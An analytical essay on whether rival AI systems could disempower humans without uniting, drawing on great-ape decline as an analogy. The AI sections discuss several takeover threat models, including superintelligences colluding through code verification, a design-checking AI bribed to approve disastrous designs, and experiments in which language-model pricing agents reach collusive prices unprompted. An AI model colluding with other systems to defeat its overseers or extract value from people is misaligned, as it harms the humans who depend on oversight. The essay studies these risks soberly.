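# Whether displacing a species requires the stronger side to act as one

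## The question and the chimpanzee comparison

Writers on artificial intelligence often compare humans facing future AI systems to chimpanzees and the other great apes facing humans. Humans are weaker than gorillas, but they control the land where gorillas live, and most great ape populations have fallen steeply as farms, mines, roads and hunters spread into their forests. As far as anyone knows, no human authority ever decided to cause this decline, and many of the people who caused it were competing or at war with one another.

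Does a stronger side have to be united to displace a weaker one, or are many rivals enough, each pursuing its own ends? The answer matters because a common reply to worries about AI is that rival companies and states will build many AI systems with different aims, so there will never be an AI side that could push humans out. But the humans who pushed out the apes were not united either.

A "side" here is either of the two populations being compared, whether or not its members act together. A side that acts as one is a bloc, which is a set of actors who pursue a shared aim against an outsider through command or agreement.

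### What the comparison was for

The worry that machines will take control from humans predates the comparison with apes. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the reasoning behind that prediction in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they will have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. He told the NZ Herald that apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

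The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and that human fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He also noted that humans get to make the first move, unlike gorillas, which had no say in the design of humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used chimpanzees to make a narrower point. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he responds to the engineer François Chollet, who had argued that machine intelligence cannot pull far ahead of ours because environment and culture limit every mind. Yudkowsky repeatedly answers that the same limits applied to chimpanzees and did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. Nobody concludes that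 humans can't build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee can't.

All three writers use the comparison to support the claim that a big enough gap in intelligence brings a big gap in power. None of them set out to explain how humans organised themselves while displacing apes.

The chimpanzee comparison has critics even as a claim about ability. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that it rests on a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards kill them, and the author knew of no pattern in which the smartest animal in a region controls the rest. The post says that something more like a qualitative divide seems to separate humans from other animals, and leaves open whether a similar divide will separate AI from humans. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think one probably will. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*,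 a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the divide to a nuclear chain reaction, which peters out at 0.98 new neutrons per neutron and explodes at 1.02. They call such a divide their best guess and add that their argument does not require it.

Several commenters under the forum post attribute the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture rather than to individual brains. Humans copy one another, keep what earlier generations learned and cooperate in large numbers. One commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. If that is right, human strength came from a sort of cooperation, which makes it harder to claim that unity played no part. But I think this gives only limited support to the case for unity, because a logger's chainsaw depends on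 the work of thousands of strangers with whom the logger has no agreement about chimpanzees.

### The reply that AI systems will be many

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) names the two pictures. In AI monotheism, one system, a "singleton", ends up controlling everything. In AI polytheism, systems of roughly equal power, whether a handful or a vast population, compete and cooperate for a long time. According to the essay, most discussion until recently assumed a singleton. The author weakly doubts that AI will improve itself as fast as most singleton scenarios require. To leave its rivals behind by improving itself, an AI must double its capability in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. If training a successor takes three to six months and the lead is also only months, the leader gets through very few cycles before the others catch up. The author is very uncertain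 about this, since an AI might learn new skills without full retraining.

Some sceptics of an AI takeover point to the polytheistic picture, in which no single AI dominates. Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, wrote in April 2024 that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Others question the assumption that AI systems would coordinate. The analyst Holden Karnofsky had argued that AIs with human-like skills, hostile aims and numbers comparable to humanity's would pose a civilisation-level problem. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this assumes fluid coordination across the whole AI population. Some people who take the danger seriously also make it conditional on coordination. The philosopher Adam Bales writes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that numerous and capable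 AI systems might be able to seize further power, "at least if they could coordinate". In a forum debate over *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant who finds a takeover by a unified agent plausible concedes that without coordination the outcome is hard to predict.

Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AIs to cooperate with one another, wrote in his reply to Chollet that it makes little difference whether one imagines "a hundred agents or a single agency", as long as the whole behaves coherently when seen from outside. The book's supplement also treats one AI and a collection of AIs as equivalent if they are carrying out a plan to empower themselves at human expense. But a collection with a plan is a bloc, so the two camps mostly dispute whether AI systems would form one and don't address the prior question of whether displacing a species requires one.

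### The argument under test

The ape case suggests that it does not. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Humans displaced the other great apes without acting as a bloc.
2. The conditions that did the work do not include unity. They were a large gap in ability, competing uses for the same land, no human dependence on apes, and little protection for them.
3. Those conditions could hold between AI-run systems and humans.

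It follows that the disempowerment of humans needs no alliance among AIs.

Dependence means that the stronger side needs something only the weaker side supplies. A palm-oil company needs nothing from an orangutan, but humans supply nearly everything that AI systems now run on, so the third premise has to be about a later time. Yudkowsky considers such a time in his reply to Chollet, where he asks why an agent that could design its own molecular machinery would still depend on most of what the human economy produces.

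*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, gives a less exotic version. It imagines two AI-run states in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its human population's every wish. The other spends less on its humans and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, perhaps absorbs the first, and may eventually dispense with its humans. The two states are rivals throughout, and their rivalry causes the harm. The example makes two large assumptions, that human labour has already lost its value and that machines already run the state.

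### What one counterexample can show

In its strict form, the reply that rivalry protects humans assumes that a stronger side always acts as a bloc when it displaces a weaker one. A single counterexample would refute this. If the first premise is true, humans displaced apes without acting as a bloc, so the assumption is false no matter how many united conquerors have displaced others.

This establishes only that displacement can happen without a bloc. It doesn't establish that displacement is likely without one, or nearly as likely as it is with one. Even if unity is unnecessary, it could still make displacement far more likely, faster, or more complete.

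One case is also a poor guide to frequency. Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky uses for another purpose in his reply to Chollet, starts from complete ignorance about the underlying rate and puts the chance of another success after M successes and N failures at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). With no cases, that gives 1/2. One displacement and no failures raises it only to 2/3, and even that overstates the evidence, because writers chose the ape case knowing how it had turned out. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that when agents with conflicting goals have met, both across species and among human groups, they have often settled into equilibria that were not catastrophic. This is evidence about how likely displacement is, but the apes remain a counterexample even if other species, such as wolves and ravens, coexist.

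A defender of the reply can also retreat to the narrower claim that unity is necessary when the weaker side is human. Apes cannot bargain, sue, own land, switch off a data centre or recruit one group of humans against another. People can do these things or their equivalents, so the ape case alone doesn't count against the narrower claim. The argument then depends on the third premise, particularly the word "could". If the four conditions might hold but probably won't, the argument shows that rivalry among AIs doesn't guarantee safety, but it gives no reason to expect disaster.

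The second premise also has a gap, because a list of four conditions that were present can omit a fifth that mattered just as much. Peace within states, long-distance trade and shared technology are all forms of cooperation among humans, and a forest frontier would look very different without them.

### Decline, displacement, disempowerment, extinction

The argument moves from what happened to apes to what might happen to people, and its terms shift between the two, so they need defining. Decline is a fall in numbers, which may reverse. Displacement is the lasting loss of the space, resources or position that a population depended on, whether or not the population dies out. An epidemic can halve a population and leave its territory intact, while a people driven off its land may later grow in number somewhere else. Extinction is the death of the last member. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas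 and orangutans all survive, so their history is a case of displacement, and an argument from it needs extra premises to support a conclusion about extinction.

Disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them, is harder to define. Bales separates two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. It can be harmless, as in an example he borrows of a basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their good. He calls it domination when it is illegitimate. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a flourishing life, and he calls its loss incapacitation. He adds a third form of disempowerment, disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

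Domination always has a victim, but one party can gain power-to without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. So even if AI systems gain power, it does not follow that humans will lose out. That conclusion requires showing either that AI systems would come to dominate humans, or that the way they acquire or use power-to would reduce humans' power-to, for instance by using up scarce resources.

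Apes mostly suffered the second fate. Humans do exercise power-over some apes, in zoos and laboratories, but a company that turns forest into plantation takes the apes' land without controlling the apes. Bales observes that this route is open to a wider range of AI systems than domination is. An AI has reason to control humans only if it is in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control them but weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance, whereas taking resources requires no such balance.

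His main worry about resources concerns systems with "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long times and large scales and so are never satisfied. But in his notes he allows for something closer to the ape case. Enough systems, each acquiring a little, might together leave humans without what they need, as locusts strip vegetation. Many systems with modest goals might also disenfranchise humans without any of them aiming to. He sets these possibilities aside because modelling the interactions would take a separate paper. They support the claim that systems could conceivably disempower humans without acting as one, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

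Disempowerment also does not have to be miserable. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. People flourish but have no say in the broad course of civilisation. Barnett, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, complained that the paper defines disempowerment too vaguely to separate worse outcomes from one in which humans receive less than 1% of world income and still live very well. The complaint is fair. Such people would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, and their security would depend on whether they held their share by enforceable right or, like gorillas in a well-run reserve, only because the stronger side allowed it. Bales also thinks disenfranchisement would raise the risk of extinction, since many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity survives,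 but that further claim needs its own defence.

### Where each premise could fail

The claim that AI-run systems could be to humans what humans were to apes is the most open to challenge, because humans start out as the owners, employers, customers and lawmakers of AI. The claim would fail if AI-run firms and states still needed human workers, taxpayers or soldiers. It would also fail if competition, law and property protected people who could no longer compete, as the economist Robin Hanson expects. And it needs a believable account of how rival systems, or the human factions relying on them, would harm people.

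The claim that human unity played no part in displacing apes depends on why separate users of a forest might ruin it when a single owner would not, whether wars among humans gave apes any relief, and what humans achieved against other species when they did act together. Even the claim that humans never acted as a bloc is less certain than it seems, because governments grant logging concessions, companies act on orders from the top, and states have signed wildlife treaties. Whether these examples count as acting as one depends on how much command or agreement is required, and about what.

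## What it means for a side to act as one

To judge whether humans acted as one in displacing the apes, we need a scale with more than two levels. The scale below has six, ordered from most to least united, with a test for each.

| Step | What the actors do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | Follow one decision-maker | If the decision-maker changed its mind, would they all change course? |
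| Explicit alliance | Communicate and agree on what each will do | Would an actor that did otherwise be breaking a promise? |
| Tacit coordination | Match one another without agreeing to | Would the behaviour stop if they could not observe one another? |
| Similar behaviour | Act alike because of shared training or incentives | Would it continue if they could not observe one another, but change if the training or incentives did? |
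| Independent action | Pursue separate ends for separate reasons | Would each carry on much the same without the others? |
| Open hostility | Try to harm one another | Would an actor accept a loss in order to weaken another? |

Only actors on the top two steps can form a bloc, though actors on lower steps may look like one to an outsider.

A side's place on this scale depends on the matter at hand, because its members can be allies about one matter and enemies about another. Two gangs may shoot at each other over a street corner while both refuse to talk to the police. For displacement, the relevant question is how far the stronger side's members are allies or enemies in their treatment of the weaker side.

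Actors can also pass the observation test without coordinating, because they watch one another in races too. A company may clear a forest quickly because it sees a rival coming, and would slow down if it saw none. But the two companies are not coordinating, since both would do better if both slowed down. In tacit coordination, the actors gain from matching one another, and each keeps to the pattern because it expects the others to.

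### The partition of Africa

Between November 1884 and February 1885, delegates from fourteen states, nearly all of them European, met in Berlin to settle rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African government took part. The states were rivals. France and Germany had fought a war in 1870–71, and Britain and France came close to one in 1898 over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Yet by 1914 European states ruled nearly all of the continent.

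Most of the borders came from later treaties between pairs of powers, not from the General Act that the delegates signed. The Act required a state that claimed a new stretch of African coast to notify the other signatories, so that they could press their own claims, and to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. This was an explicit agreement, because a power that ignored these rules would have been breaking a promise. But the promises were about how the powers would treat one another, and no power had to help another conquer anybody.

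The colonial powers came closer to acting as a bloc with the Brussels Conference Act of 1890. Its stated purpose was to suppress the slave trade, and it restricted imports of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. Each power gave up sales its own traders wanted, and the restrictions kept Africans weaker. Some guns still got through, and Ethiopia, which bought rifles from rival powers, stayed independent.

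The agreements probably mattered less to Africans than to Europeans. France had already taken Algeria and Tunisia, and Britain had occupied Egypt, before the Berlin Conference. The agreements helped decide which European state got which territory, and at what cost, but conquest was well under way without them. So the partition is good evidence that rivals can strike a deal over a weaker side and remain rivals, but much weaker evidence that they need a deal to conquer it.

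### Sellers who never agree

Competing sellers are another hard case. They want one another's customers, but they all gain if prices stay high, and the customers, who are outsiders, pay more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues, who use the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without anyone designing them to collude.

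Most experiments of this kind gave every seller the same algorithm, but Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed different ones. Four simulated firms each sold one product that cost 1.00 to make, and a language model set each firm's price. Lee told the models to maximise long-run profit and showed them everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds. The models could not send messages, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four vendors, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each of 11 mixes 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

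In this market the competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist that owned all four firms would charge 2.05. At the monopoly price each firm earns 0.20 a round, but a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs would earn 0.34, so there is a strong temptation to undercut. Lee measured how far the firms resisted it with the index

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

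which is 0 if the firms earn only competitive profits and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would.

Four firms running Anthropic's Claude averaged 0.79 on the index, four running Google's Gemini averaged 0.72, and four running DeepSeek scored only 0.24. Four firms running OpenAI's GPT scored below zero because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and they lost sales. When Lee put two Gemini firms with two Claude firms, the index reached 0.92, higher than either model scored alongside only its own copies. With one firm running each vendor's model, it fell to 0.02, and half of the runs ended near the competitive price. Customers did best in that most varied market, but the Gemini and Claude result shows that a mix of vendors doesn't always protect them.

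In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the observation test to see whether these firms were coordinating tacitly or just behaving alike. In a market with two sellers, prices stayed around the monopoly level when the models could see each other's prices. When the researchers hid the rival's price, the gap between the actual and the competitive price roughly halved. They did only five runs per condition, and the runs varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hiding prices also does not always restore competition. In one run with two differently configured models, the one that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, raised its price after its rival did, and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds.

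So only part of the high price seems to depend on the models watching each other. Lee's data also suggest that training accounts for some of it. Gemini firms opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model, before seeing a rival's price. After the first 30 rounds, both models mostly stopped reacting. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini firms cut their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. In textbook collusion, the fear of retaliation keeps prices up, but these firms rarely retaliated. I'd put them somewhere between tacit coordination and similar behaviour.

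The all-GPT market is in some ways the most useful one for the comparison with apes. The GPT firms never settled on a price and almost never mentioned cooperation in their notes. Their customers still paid 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price, and did about as badly as they would have under a cartel. The sellers did badly too. The customers' losses in that market had little to do with how united the sellers were.

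There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Competition law generally doesn't treat high prices as collusion unless there is an agreement, so customers can pay near-monopoly prices without any seller breaking the law.

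### Laws that leave the apes out

The law is a very large system of human cooperation that mostly excludes apes. Courts and police protect people from one another, and they treat a forest as something that a person, company or state can own. A plantation company can invest for decades because a court will stop other companies from seizing its land. Unless a conservation law applies, the company can legally fell the trees in which an orangutan nests.

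Humans are not a bloc against apes, because they never promised one another to keep apes out. They made rules for themselves and mostly didn't think about apes. When New Zealand restricted experiments on great apes in 1999, it broke no agreement with other countries, and none of them treated the change as a betrayal. If a cartel member started helping customers, the other members would treat that as a betrayal.

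Excluding apes from property rights helped to displace them, because secure ownership makes it worthwhile for people to clear land. AI-run firms could likewise honour contracts with one another and ignore human claims, without any plan to harm humans. But humans, unlike apes, already have legal claims, so AI systems could treat humans as humans treat apes only if someone stopped enforcing those claims or let them lapse.

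### Unity at a lower level

A more serious objection is that displacing apes did require unity, but only within groups of humans, not across the whole species. Humans worked in bands, firms and states, each of which could get many people to work toward the same goal. A logging company would not clear much forest if every driver and sawyer followed a private plan.

The objection is right about the lower level, inside each company, but it doesn't support the idea that rivalry protects the weaker side. That idea was about rivalry *between* the strong actors, and unity inside each company doesn't limit how hostile companies can be to one another.

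How large the united group has to be depends on the harm. A group of any size can clear forest, and the losses add up. A company that fells 100 hectares removes 100 hectares of habitat, whatever anyone else does. Overthrowing a government is different, because an attempt with a tenth of the necessary strength usually achieves nothing. AI systems might need unity on a very large scale if they could disempower humans only by defeating the world's armies, but the unity inside an ordinary firm might be enough if they could do it by gradually taking over land, income and decisions.

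Unity at that level would also be easy to achieve. A firm that replaces its staff with AI systems already has owners, managers and a budget to direct them, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model with the same training. It is harder to say whether systems that belong to rival firms or states would join forces.

### Would rival AI systems ally against humans?

Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate with one another once they are far more intelligent than humans. In a 2022 list of the dangers of advanced AI on MIRI's website, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that they could make deals by examining one another's code to verify that promises were binding, and that humans could not take part because they can't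 reason reliably about such code.

He illustrates this with two AIs that humans have set against each other: a designer of tiny machines that secretly wants staples, and a checker of those designs that secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that is disastrous for humans. The two would never need to exchange a message or share a goal. This case is hard to place on the scale because it involves a binding promise, as an explicit alliance does, but works only because each AI can see what the other is like, as in tacit coordination.

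Yudkowsky and Soares make the point less technically in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page of their book's supplement. They compare the situation to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. At first the sociopaths are split into warring factions, which helps the children, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. The arrangement lasts only until the sociopaths can take the children's treasure. But the comparison assumes that no faction cares about any of the children. If some AI systems were aligned, meaning they did what their owners wanted, they would have a reason to protect at least their owners, and an alliance of all the AIs against all the humans would be harder to form.

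In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system to defeat the checks that competition provides, a view he attributes to Yudkowsky. He expects many suppliers to sell AIs of similar ability, and competition among them to limit the harm any one can do, as it does among armies and employers today.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that rivals don't have to merge, or even stop fighting, to cut a weaker party out of their deals. His main example is European colonialism. European states fought one another constantly and still divided up much of the world, and a Native American who relied on their balance of power for protection would have been badly mistaken. He thinks AIs that coordinate no better than humans would probably still seize power together once they were likely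 to succeed.

He also argues that several AIs might first team up with humans against another AI. But if the AIs keep growing stronger relative to humans, each will eventually find humans more of a burden than a help, and the next alliance will leave humans out. He adds that rival factions may never form, since many AIs could be copies of one model or products of similar training.

Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. He pointed out that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not begin as the servants of particular horses. Kokotajlo responded with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people hire more and more Europeans until the newcomers outnumber them a hundred to one and run the whole economy. He doubted that the islanders would stay in charge just because the Europeans had arrived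 as servants.

Kokotajlo has the stronger argument on the narrow point, because doubts about a merger are weak evidence against a limited deal like the one European powers made in Berlin. His argument about shifting alliances is weaker, because it holds only once AI systems no longer depend on people. While they still need people to run power stations and chip factories, a faction that kept its people's loyalty would have an advantage over one that had discarded them. His history is also selective, since some weaker peoples managed to play empires off against one another.

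### What current systems do

No existing AI can do what Yudkowsky describes, but researchers have tested whether today's models take one another's side. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the participants had no labels, the models went along with them 13.3% of the time. Labeling the participants as AI assistants raised this to 17.4%, while labeling them as humans did not change it significantly (11.8%).

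Other results in the same experiment suggest that this apparent slight preference for AIs was really a preference for whatever group the prompt had put the models in. When the wrong answers came from a rival family of models, the models went along only 6.9% of the time. The gap was widest when the models were split into meaningless Blue and Green groups, with 16.4% following their own colour and 4.2% following the other. Asking them to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects. So there is little sign of loyalty to AIs in general, though it isn't reassuring that a single sentence in a prompt can change which group the models favour.

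Agreeing with a wrong answer is also very different from acting together. In a more direct case, Basu (2026) reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that many OpenAI agents meant to work independently had organised themselves and acted together, although they all belonged to one company and had the same task.

Rival systems with conflicting goals are a harder test, and Lee's pricing experiment comes closer to it. In that experiment, models from competing vendors sometimes took nearly a monopolist's profit from their customers without agreeing to anything. But an equation stood in for the customers, so they could buy less but could not complain to a regulator, switch off the models or start their own firm.

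## How great apes were displaced

The claim that humans displaced the other great apes without acting as a bloc means that people caused the apes' losses, and that those people were not following a command or an agreement to push apes out. Biologists have measured the losses far better than the causes.

### Counting nests

Wild apes avoid people, so survey teams mostly count the beds of bent branches that apes build each night. A team walks straight lines through the forest, called transects, and records every nest it sees. If it sees n nests along L kilometres, the number of apes per square kilometre is

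D = n / (2wL × r × t),

where w is the effective distance in kilometres at which the team can spot nests on either side, r is the number of nests an ape builds per day, and t is the number of days a nest lasts. Thirty nests along 10 km, visible out to 15 metres, come to 100 nests per square kilometre. If each ape builds one nest a day and nests last 100 days, that means one ape per square kilometre. If nests rot in 50 days, the same count means two. Nests rot at different speeds in different forests, so it is safer to compare one place across years than to compare two places.

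Apes breed so slowly that small extra losses can turn growth into decline. Ryan and Walsh (2011), in *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes*, put the fastest growth of a chimpanzee population at about 2% a year. If hunters kill 1% of such a population each year, it can still grow, but if they kill 3%, it shrinks by about 1% a year and halves in about 70 years.

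Ryan and Walsh also modelled how long 320 gorillas, in a forest with room for 400, would take to recover from a single disease outbreak. With an optimistic growth rate of 3.7%, the gorillas would need 5 years to recover from a respiratory infection that killed 4% of them, and 131 years to recover from an Ebola outbreak that killed 96%. Ryan and Walsh assumed no second outbreak during the recovery.

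The Tapanuli orangutan of northern Sumatra has the least room for further losses, with a population of about 716 according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). Researchers told Down To Earth that sustained extra losses of more than 1% a year could push the species further towards extinction. One percent is about seven animals, so about seven people who didn't know of one another could cause losses on that scale by each killing one orangutan a year.

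### Western chimpanzees

Western chimpanzees, which live from Senegal to Ghana, declined by an estimated 80.2% between 1990 and 2014. This standard estimate comes from Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*. They compared nest counts from two different years at each of 20 sites in Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea and Liberia, then averaged the estimated changes in nests per kilometre, giving more weight to larger populations. This gave a decline of 5.96% a year, which compounds to 77% over the 24 years. A simpler calculation gave 7.1% a year, or 83% overall. The published 80.2% comes from averaging the two annual rates. The chimpanzees' range also shrank by 20%.

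The overall percentage is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the annual decline that runs from practically zero to 35%. Fourteen of the sites are in Côte d'Ivoire, the country with the worst losses. About 17,700 of the roughly 25,000 chimpanzees at the surveyed sites live in the Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea, where the counts show no significant change. The abstract reports significant falls at 12 sites, but the estimate for one of the 12, Cavally forest, is positive, which would mean a rise.

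The losses at particular sites are harder to doubt. Duékoué forest in Côte d'Ivoire had an estimated 356 chimpanzees in 1990 and none in 2007. Marahoué National Park had about 1,400 in 1990. Kühl and colleagues now list that population as gone and blame poor management, weak law enforcement and uncontrolled settlement inside the park.

The researchers attribute the wider decline to illegal hunting, habitat loss and disease, and behind these to poverty, civil conflict, farming, mining, new infrastructure and a lack of law enforcement. In Côte d'Ivoire they point to rapid population growth, migration from the Sahel, and plantations of coffee, cocoa and oil palm. They drew these causes from earlier research and their own knowledge of the region, and did not measure how much any of them contributed. Date was the only explanatory factor of interest in their models, so the models can show that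 nests disappeared but not why. None of these causes is a campaign against chimpanzees, though some, such as industrial farming, involve a good deal of organisation.

In Fouta Djallon, by contrast, chimpanzees persist. The largest ethnic group there, the Fulani, traditionally believe that chimpanzees are the ancestors of humans, and do not kill or eat them. Kühl and colleagues think the chimpanzees persist partly for this reason and partly because natural conditions are favourable.

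### Forests without apes

Forest clearing does not fully explain the decline of apes in Gabon, where about 80% of the original forest was still standing around 2000. *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa* (Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues, 2003) compared nest surveys from 1998–2002 with a national survey from 1981–1983 and estimated that the combined number of gorillas and chimpanzees had fallen by 56% (95% interval 35% to 70%). The true fall may have been larger, because the later teams mostly visited places where they expected to find many large animals.

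Distance from the nearest of Gabon's four main cities best predicted where apes remained, accounting for 61% of the variation in how often teams found groups of nests. Walsh and colleagues concluded that commercial hunting was the main cause of the decline. This is also an inference, because distance from a city is a proxy for hunting and for anything else that decreases with distance.

Ebola was the other cause. In Minkébé, a roadless forest in the north-east, a 1991 team found 75 groups of nests along 20 km of transect. By 2000, surveys covering more than 2,700 km found 91 groups. Minkébé showed little sign of heavy hunting, and hunters reported finding many dead apes. Ryan and Walsh estimate that Ebola killed roughly a third of the world's gorillas over two decades. So some of the decline was not displacement by humans, although hunting makes it harder for a population to recover from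 an epidemic.

Hardly anyone had noticed the apes' decline. Princeton University, where Walsh worked, pointed out that estimates as recent as 1995 showed ape numbers as relatively stable. Earlier researchers had assumed that apes still lived at normal densities wherever the forest was standing. This is fairly strong evidence against a plan, since people could hardly have agreed to cause a decline that specialists didn't know was happening.

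Later work extended the finding to most of Africa. Scientific American's *Great Apes’ Biggest Threat Is Human Activity, Not Habitat Loss* describes a study, with Kühl as senior author, of 156 sites with apes and 134 without. The researchers compared seven possible predictors, including rainfall, intact habitat, national income, corruption and local food taboos. The strongest predictor was the human footprint, which combines population density, roads, light pollution and other development. Sites with a larger footprint had fewer apes, even where large areas of habitat were intact. Kühl attributes this to hunters using roads and other infrastructure to reach places that used to be remote.

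Forest loss matters more for orangutans. Siregar (2026), in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, estimates that 11,694 Sumatran orangutans remain, 19.5% fewer than in 2011. Forest loss accounted for 76% of the variation in population change between areas, though that doesn't mean it caused 76% of the deaths. According to PanEco's *New study reveals*, the orangutans' range lost only 4.6% of its forest over the same period, so clearing alone would explain the decline only if the cleared areas had held far more orangutans than average. Some populations also declined much more than their forest loss predicted. Mongabay (2026) reports that the researchers suspect killing, conflict with people and the breaking up of habitat.

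### One logging road

The link between logging and hunting in Central Africa shows how people with separate aims can displace apes. A logging company obtains a concession in a remote forest and builds a road to get the timber out. It cuts a few valuable kinds of tree and leaves most of the others standing. If nobody else used the road, many apes might well survive the logging.

Walsh and colleagues describe how logging roads turned hunting from a way of feeding a village into a business. Villages near the roads hunted much more than villages without access to a market, and organised groups rode logging vehicles deep into the forest, sometimes into parks and reserves. They hunted for money, and apes were seldom the main target. Degrève, Erazo and colleagues (2026), in *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, mapped signs of hunters and chimpanzees for a year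 at Mount Nimba, a reserve on the border of Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire. Hunters there also mostly seek other animals, in this case smaller mammals, but they still disturb chimpanzees and can injure or kill them by accident. Local custom forbids hunting chimpanzees, though hunters from elsewhere may not share the taboo.

People bought wild meat for food, and few of them seem to have wanted apes in particular. Of 98 people interviewed in Libreville, the capital of Gabon, 41 named gorilla as a meat they did not eat. In remote Gabonese villages, wild meat cost about a third as much as chicken, beef or fish. In Libreville it cost 50% more than those foods, and households ate it on only about 2% of days. Walsh and colleagues therefore suspected that smaller towns had become the main urban market, and they noted that logging workers ate more wild meat than local villagers.

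A road also makes it practical to farm land that was once too far from a market, and each farmer needs only a small field. Small-scale farming and logging cause around 70% of the direct forest loss in the Tapanuli orangutan's habitat, according to Mongabay. Public debate has largely concerned a hydropower dam, a gold mine and geothermal energy, as the University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world’s rarest great ape* (2026) notes. These large projects are easier to campaign against because each has an owner.

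Settlers bring human diseases. Apes that wander through fields or drink from contaminated streams can pick up intestinal parasites and bacteria from people, though biologists have rarely proved that a particular infection came from humans. Ebola is not an example of this, since the virus lives in forest animals and hit apes hardest in remote areas.

Each stage involved agreements, but none of them was made to displace apes. The company needed a permit from the government, the hunters needed customers, and somebody let the hunters ride on the trucks. The company could build its road without asking the hunters, and the farmers could clear their fields without asking the company or the hunters.

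The hunters fail one test of independent action, because many of them could not have reached the forest or sold what they shot without the loggers. But depending on the loggers' roads is different from having an agreement with them. The loggers gained nothing from the hunting except perhaps cheaper food for their workers, and would have logged without it.

The loggers could also have broken this chain of events by paying guards to keep hunters off the road. In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) analysed nest counts from 59 sites in five Central African countries. Where there were no guards, both gorillas and chimpanzees were less common near roads. Guarded sites showed no such pattern for chimpanzees, and gorillas there were slightly more common near roads. Managers may post guards where apes are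 already plentiful, so part of the difference may predate the guards. Even so, most of the harm from roads seems to come from people whom nobody stops. Guards cover only 23% of these apes' range.

### Diseases from researchers and tourists

Some of the people who harmed apes were trying to help them. Before researchers can study apes or tourists can see them, guides have to accustom the apes to people, often through years of daily visits. Those visits expose the apes to human viruses, to which they have little resistance. Köster, Lapuente and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Human-Borne Pathogens* and found that respiratory disease is now the leading cause of death among wild chimpanzees accustomed to people.

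Chimpanzees at Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire, a long-running research site, suffered four outbreaks between 2004 and 2006. Researchers detected two viruses that commonly cause coughs and colds in people. At Mahale in Tanzania, nine infants died in large outbreaks in 2003, 2005 and 2006, and nine other chimpanzees have not been seen since the 2006 outbreak. Researchers also found such viruses in 12 of 20 samples from sick mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes in 2012 and 2013, and in none of 81 samples from gorillas that seemed healthy.

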